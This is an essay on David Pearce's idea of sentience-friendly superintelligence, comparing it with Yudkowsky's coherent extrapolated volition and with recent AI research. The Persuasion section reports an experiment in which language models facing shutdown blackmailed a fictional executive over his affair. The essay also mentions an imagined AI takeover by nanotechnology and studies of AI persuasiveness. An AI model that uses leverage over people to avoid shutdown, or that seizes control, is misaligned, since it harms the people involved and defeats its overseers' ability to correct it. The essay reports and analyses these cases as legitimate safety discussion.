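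Andrés Gómez Emilsson abandons more of the practical objection than Pearce does. On Qualia Computing, he imagines an AI that takes over the world with nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules). It models people only as much as it needs to succeed, based on their past behavior.

An AI that had only watched people shop and vote might badly misjudge how they would react to a takeover by nanotechnology, because nobody has ever lived through one. If its machines spread fast enough, though, it might need to know very little about people. Gómez Emilsson claims only that the case is possible in principle, and he offers no evidence that anyone could build such a system.

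### Tests of mind-reading

When Pearce wrote the chapter in 2012, people could only guess how well an unfeeling machine might understand them. Large language models now provide evidence, because Pearce's 2024 slides place them in what he calls "the zombie realm". By his own classification, anything these models can do does not require feeling.

Psychologists have given language models many tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, published in a journal in 2025, Winnie Street and colleagues used short stories followed by true-or-false statements. The hardest statements had six layers, along the lines of "she thinks that he hopes that they believe". GPT-4, a model from 2023, did about as well as adult humans overall and better on the six-layer statements. Pearce requires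 this skill in his third criterion for full-spectrum superintelligence, and his early slides mention fifth- and sixth-order thinking to show how demanding it is.

Researchers disagree about what such scores mean. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to a familiar puzzle could make an earlier model answer wrongly. In the puzzle, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". The model correctly answered that someone who read the label would expect chocolate, but it gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. It may have learned what usually follows in such stories.

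A model may also correctly identify what someone believes but fail to use that information. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues described a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that such a person wouldn't know about the problem, but it was right only about half the time when asked what the person would do next, such as pay for the crisps or complain about them. Matthew Riemer and colleagues reported a similar gap in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025). In games such as rock, paper, scissors, some models could predict the next move of an opponent with a very simple strategy but didn't choose the move that would beat it.

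These failures are the best current evidence for Pearce's practical charge, since a schemer that can't act on what it knows isn't much of a threat. But most of the models in these studies were old by late 2026, and Gu's team found that GPT-4o predicted behaviour much better when they reminded it of its own answer about what the person knew. The weakness doesn't seem to come from a lack of feelings, since a reminder can largely fix it.

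Marcel Binz and colleagues tested prediction more directly in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They trained a language model, Centaur, on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. It then predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. Critics found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed the task instructions, so it may have relied on patterns in people's answers without understanding what those people were trying to do. Such patterns are enough to predict that Fred will catch his usual bus, but they may be of little use for predicting what he will do if the buses stop running.

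### Persuasion

A machine that wanted people to leave it switched on would have to persuade them as well as predict their thinking. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political party. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without them, it was about as persuasive as a human. Human opponents did not become significantly more persuasive when they had the same facts.

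Those humans were ordinary members of the public. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested AI systems against specialists. The systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

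This is hard to reconcile with Pearce's expectations. Champion debaters and canvassers have everything he thinks a computer lacks, including feelings, a self and a lifetime among other people, and they are unusually good at using it. The donations matter too, because people sometimes tell a researcher they have changed their minds just to be polite, but they are less likely to give away money for that reason.

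An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and others, 2025), suggests how machines might persuade people without reading them closely. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring the conversation to the individual made little difference. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Pearce might say that the models still don't understand anyone. He could be right, but a machine might not need to understand people to persuade them to leave it switched on.

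Persuading people to give to charity is very different from persuading them to hand over the planet. Donors usually approve of the cause already, and nobody in these studies had been warned that the machine was an enemy. An engineer who could switch the machine off might be much harder to persuade.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested something closer to Pearce's example in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one test, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon, and other messages revealed that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and several competitors' models did so about as often. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to stay in operation, and said they knew of no such case in real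 use. The experiment shows that a program can work out what a man is afraid of and use it to protect itself, which is much of what Pearce said a dangerous machine would need to do. It can't show whether a real executive would have given in, because this one was fictional.

The models learned all this from the writings of beings who feel, as Pearce can point out, and that may explain why they are so good at it. But they can still use what they learned to harm people.

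### If the models have feelings

Pearce's practical charge is that reading people well requires feeling. Language models' success at reading people counts against it only if the models feel nothing, which Pearce believes but not everyone accepts. In 2023 David Chalmers thought the language models of the time were probably not conscious, but he took seriously the possibility that their successors might be before long. Someone who suspects that today's models have experiences could keep Pearce's view and treat the models' success as a sign that they feel.

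Pearce can't say that Claude Opus 4 felt something without abandoning his claim that digital computers are zombies, and with it his theory of how brains bind experience. He would also have to explain why the model blackmailed the executive, since understanding the man's fear didn't make it any kinder to him. Pearce could answer, as he does about sociopaths, that the understanding was shallow, but it was still deep enough for the model to choose the right threat.

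## Friendly to sentience, not to humans in particular

A superintelligence that cared about every being capable of feeling might still be bad for humans. In his 2012 chapter, Pearce writes that such a mind would no more favour humans than it would favour "Aryans". He finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want humans, whom he calls "omnivorous killer apes", to exist in their present form. He says it might turn your matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel", though it couldn't wantonly hurt you.

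In "Humans and Intelligent Machines", Pearce imagines a world where the Nazis won the Second World War and researchers warn their colleagues about superintelligence that isn't Aryan-friendly. He thinks "human-friendly superintelligence" may one day sound just as bad. He argues that a factory-farmed pig is at least as sentient as a toddler who can't yet talk, and he doubts that a mind that understood both would judge us more leniently than we judge people who kill children.

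The comparison is unfair to people who only want AI not to kill humans, since such an AI could also be kind to pigs. But it does apply to an AI that served only human interests, including our interest in cheap pork. Pearce therefore uses "friendly" AI to mean sentience-friendly AI, which is good for all beings that can feel. This definition specifies which beings count, but not what would be good for them.

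### What humanity would want

Pearce contrasts sentience-friendliness with a proposal in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is there. A helper who knew it was in box B would see that Fred, in a sense, wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this sense Fred's volition. He proposes that an AI should model the minds of all living humans and work out what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those wishes agreed.

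In Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a muddled preference held by 60 per cent. He also wanted it to be easier for our wiser selves to veto something than to demand it. If they came to value cheesecake enormously for reasons we couldn't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, though it might stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. He wasn't sure that these rules belonged in the first version of the system, whose main job would be to find out what people would want to replace it with.

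Only humans take part at the start, so a pig's suffering counts only if wiser humans would care about it. Yudkowsky hopes they would. He lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that may one day horrify us, and he would let humanity's extrapolated wishes decide whether to give chimpanzees a say. But he admits that most people might still be selfish after this reflection, and might let anyone with a computer create sentient beings and torture them. As a safeguard, he considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI.

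Yudkowsky starts with humans because any standard we use to judge humanity has to come from a human brain. Pearce thinks the pig's pain is bad no matter what any human would conclude. If Pearce is right, Yudkowsky's method could give the wrong answer even if it worked perfectly.

### Pearce's objections

Pearce doubts that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would give a single answer. He compares it with Rousseau's "general will", the idea that a people has a common will aimed at the common good. Most people might agree to CEV and then disagree about what it required, so they would need a "meta-CEV" to reconcile their versions. Yudkowsky expects the system to revise itself, but he concedes that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final systems. This partly supports Pearce's objection, since the programmers would have to choose where to start.

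Pearce also points out that people's beliefs and values are often false or contradictory, and asks how anyone could combine them into one consistent set of goals. Extrapolation would correct some of the errors, as it corrects Fred's mistake about the boxes. Where people still disagreed, the AI could leave the question undecided. It might then do very little, but Yudkowsky would prefer that to having it guess. He wants the attempt to "fail visibly and safely" if humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate.

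Pearce's most interesting objection is that the method might succeed and give an answer nobody expects. If people are really seeking pleasure, fully informed people might ask the AI to turn them into utilitronium, matter arranged for maximum pleasure. Pearce quotes a drug user's warning, "Don't try heroin. It's too good", and suggests that utilitronium would feel far better than heroin. But a woman who knew exactly how good heroin felt might still refuse it because she wanted to bring up her children. And if better knowledge does lead people to choose utilitronium, Pearce should expect a full-spectrum superintelligence to choose it too, since it would know more about pleasure than anyone.

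### A wave of utilitronium

Classical utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. The matter in a human body, a forest or a planet could presumably produce far more pleasure than it does now if someone rearranged it for that purpose. Pearce says ideal superintelligences would conceivably have to follow this reasoning and send a "utilitronium shockwave" across the cosmos, converting everything it reached.

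He distinguishes this from wireheading, in which someone stimulates their own brain's pleasure centres and loses interest in everything else. Wireheads are mostly a danger to themselves, because they have no urge to convert others. An advanced civilisation would have to design the wave deliberately.

The wave would end all existing life. It would probably end intelligence too, because a mind in unvarying bliss would not feel that one thing was better or worse than another, and so would have nothing to guide its choices. Pearce acknowledges that this looks like the opposite of a friendly outcome. He is also unsure which outcome a utilitarian calculation would favour. One ecstatic mind the size of Jupiter might be worth more than a vast number of tiny specks of bliss, or it might be better to use utilitronium to power the reward systems of living creatures and put off redesigning the cosmos.

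One objection is that the wave would kill people just as a machine that turned them into paperclips would. Pearce replies that this assumes a person remains the same individual over time, which he finds hard to defend in philosophy or physics. If nobody persists from one moment to the next, the wave doesn't cut short a life that would otherwise have continued.

By the same reasoning, the paperclip maximizer wouldn't cut any lives short either, and the only thing wrong with paperclips would be that they don't feel anything.

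### Raising the set point

In Pearce's other, much gentler outcome, the abolitionist project would raise everyone's hedonic set point until even the low points of life felt wonderful. Moods would still rise and fall, which he thinks intelligent creatures need to respond to what happens around them. People could keep most of their projects and tastes, including, in Pearce's example, a preference for Mozart over Morrissey.

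Pearce offers this as an alternative or supplement to coherent extrapolated volition. One advantage is that people wouldn't have to settle their moral disagreements first. He says it requires only that their ethics don't commit them to perpetuating involuntary suffering.

That is mostly right, but supporters would disagree about whether to stop there. A classical utilitarian who gave future happiness the same weight as present happiness would treat the higher set point as a stage on the way to utilitronium. Pearce also expects superhappy life to involve kinds of experience "alien beyond human comprehension", so it's hard to know how much of what we value now would survive.

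Other animals would keep fewer of their preferences. In *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes*, a talk he gave in February, Pearce (2026) proposes editing predators' genes to turn them into plant-eaters, and using contraception and engineered genes to control animal populations that hunger and predators now keep down. Gazelles would benefit greatly, but the project wouldn't preserve the preferences of lions, because the descendants of lions that hunt would no longer want to.

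### Which would it choose?

The following table compares three possible futures, using invented figures for the total suffering and happiness in each.

| Future | Suffering | Happiness | Existing beings who survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 | None |
| Utilitronium | 0 | 1,000 | None |
| Raised set points | 0 | 100 | Nearly all |

A mind that wanted only to end suffering would have no reason to prefer one of these outcomes to another. Pearce acknowledges this, noting that some value systems would count a universe full of paperclips as sentience-friendly, and he cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is a harm. A mind that wanted the most happiness would choose utilitronium, while one that refused to end anybody's life would raise hedonic set points.

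All three minds could understand every feeling in the world perfectly. So even if such understanding would make a mind care about everyone, as Pearce argues, it wouldn't determine what the mind did for them.

Pearce could answer that a mind that understood your whole point of view would know that you wanted to go on living. That is a good reason to expect it to leave you alone, but it is hard to reconcile with his hedonism. If only pleasure and pain matter in the end, your wish to live matters because of how you feel when it is satisfied or frustrated, and a painless conversion would leave nobody to feel frustrated. Pearce can rule out the wave by giving weight to what people want as well as how they feel, but he then has to explain why a superintelligence would do the same.

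In his 2026 talk, Pearce treats a classical utilitarian superintelligence as a possible threat to all existing life. His remedy is "High-Tech Jainism", after the Indian religion known for its strict rule against harming living things. He wants the sanctity of all sentient life "enshrined both in law and in code". The rule is sensible because it would forbid a superintelligence from destroying existing life, but it has to be added separately, since a mind could fully understand how everyone feels without accepting any such rule.

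### Who the superintelligence would be

Pearce envisions a superintelligence made up mostly of greatly altered humans. His 2024 slides describe it as a combination of "Zombie ASI" (artificial superintelligence without experience), "neurochips" and "supersentient, genetically rewritten biological minds". The software supplies the calculating power, and the chips connect it to living brains, which do the feeling.

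Pearce describes how people might become superintelligent. A "biohacker" would test a change to her genes in a computer simulation, adjust it, and run the simulation again before altering herself. She might also use stem cells to grow new neurons, and enlarge her skull to make room for them. She could then use her greater intelligence to design better tools for the next round of changes. The principle behind this is what Pearce, following David Chalmers, calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

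The formula doesn't specify which part of the combined mind would make the decisions. Suppose the chip in a woman's head plans far better than she does. She might check its advice at first but eventually approve whatever it proposed, as drivers do with a satnav. Her compassion would then make little difference to what the combined system did, unless she could tell when its plans were cruel.

The stages before full-spectrum superintelligence could be dangerous too. In a comment under Pearce's excerpt on Qualia Computing, Andrés Gómez Emilsson says that a partly conscious superintelligence might have enormous power and use new states of consciousness for its own purposes. He doesn't count such a mind as full-spectrum, because it wouldn't understand every point of view, but people trying to build a full-spectrum mind might well produce a partial one first.

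### Generations and months

Pearce thinks adults might edit their own genes later this century, while inherited gains would take hundreds of years or more to build up. He admits that proper long-term trials would take decades and expects many biohackers to skip them. He also expects political compromises over human enhancement to be unavoidable "for centuries to come", because many religious and conservative people won't want it for themselves or their children.

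Machines are improving much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for a stricter version that requires an 80 per cent success rate. A girl conceived today with edited genes won't turn 18 until the mid-2040s. At one doubling every four months, the task length would double 54 times during an 18-year childhood. Nobody can sensibly project the trend that far, but machines could still outpace her even if it slowed a great deal.

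The feedback loop of self-improvement that Pearce hoped for in biology may be starting in software instead. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need independent confirmation.

None of this measures feeling. Pearce wrote in his chapter that a chart of progress in digital sentience would show "no progress whatsoever". He can also fairly say that better AI will speed up genetics. AI may find useful genes in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to wait for a child to grow up to learn how changing them had affected her as an adult.

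### If the machines come first

Pearce concedes that if an intelligence explosion is as close as some people claim, neither coherent extrapolated volition nor raised set points could realistically be achieved in time. There could then be a period, perhaps a long one, with very capable machines but no full-spectrum superintelligence, so nobody could rely on its benevolence. An unfeeling optimiser could meanwhile do great harm without understanding what it was doing.

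The first ingredient in Pearce's formula, the "Zombie ASI", is what AI safety researchers fear. People would have to make it safe before joining it to anyone's brain, so they couldn't rely on the finished mind's compassion to do so. His route to a benevolent superintelligence therefore depends on first solving much of the problem that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe.

"High-Tech Jainism" is the closest Pearce comes to a solution. But if he is right that software can't know what feeling is, people would have to tell it which creatures can feel, and they don't agree about insects. They would also have to decide what counts as harm. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 against giving an AI a few fine moral principles, because it might obey them at the expense of everything they left out. His example was *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard their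 liberty. In Pearce's plan, AI would watch every cubic metre of the living world to protect the creatures in it. If it applied that rule too literally, it might stop people from climbing mountains.

Yudkowsky wanted any such system to have a way out in case its programmers chose the wrong principles. Pearce has even more reason to want one, because he thinks the machine could never learn from its own experience that it was making anyone miserable.

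Pearce considers men armed with AI a greater danger than rogue software. That danger grows if machines improve in months while human nature takes centuries to change. Human extinction would be especially bad on his view, because he thinks care for the rest of the universe "depends on biological humanity surviving to become posthuman superintelligence". If a machine or a war killed everyone first, nobody would be left to help wild animals such as gazelles.
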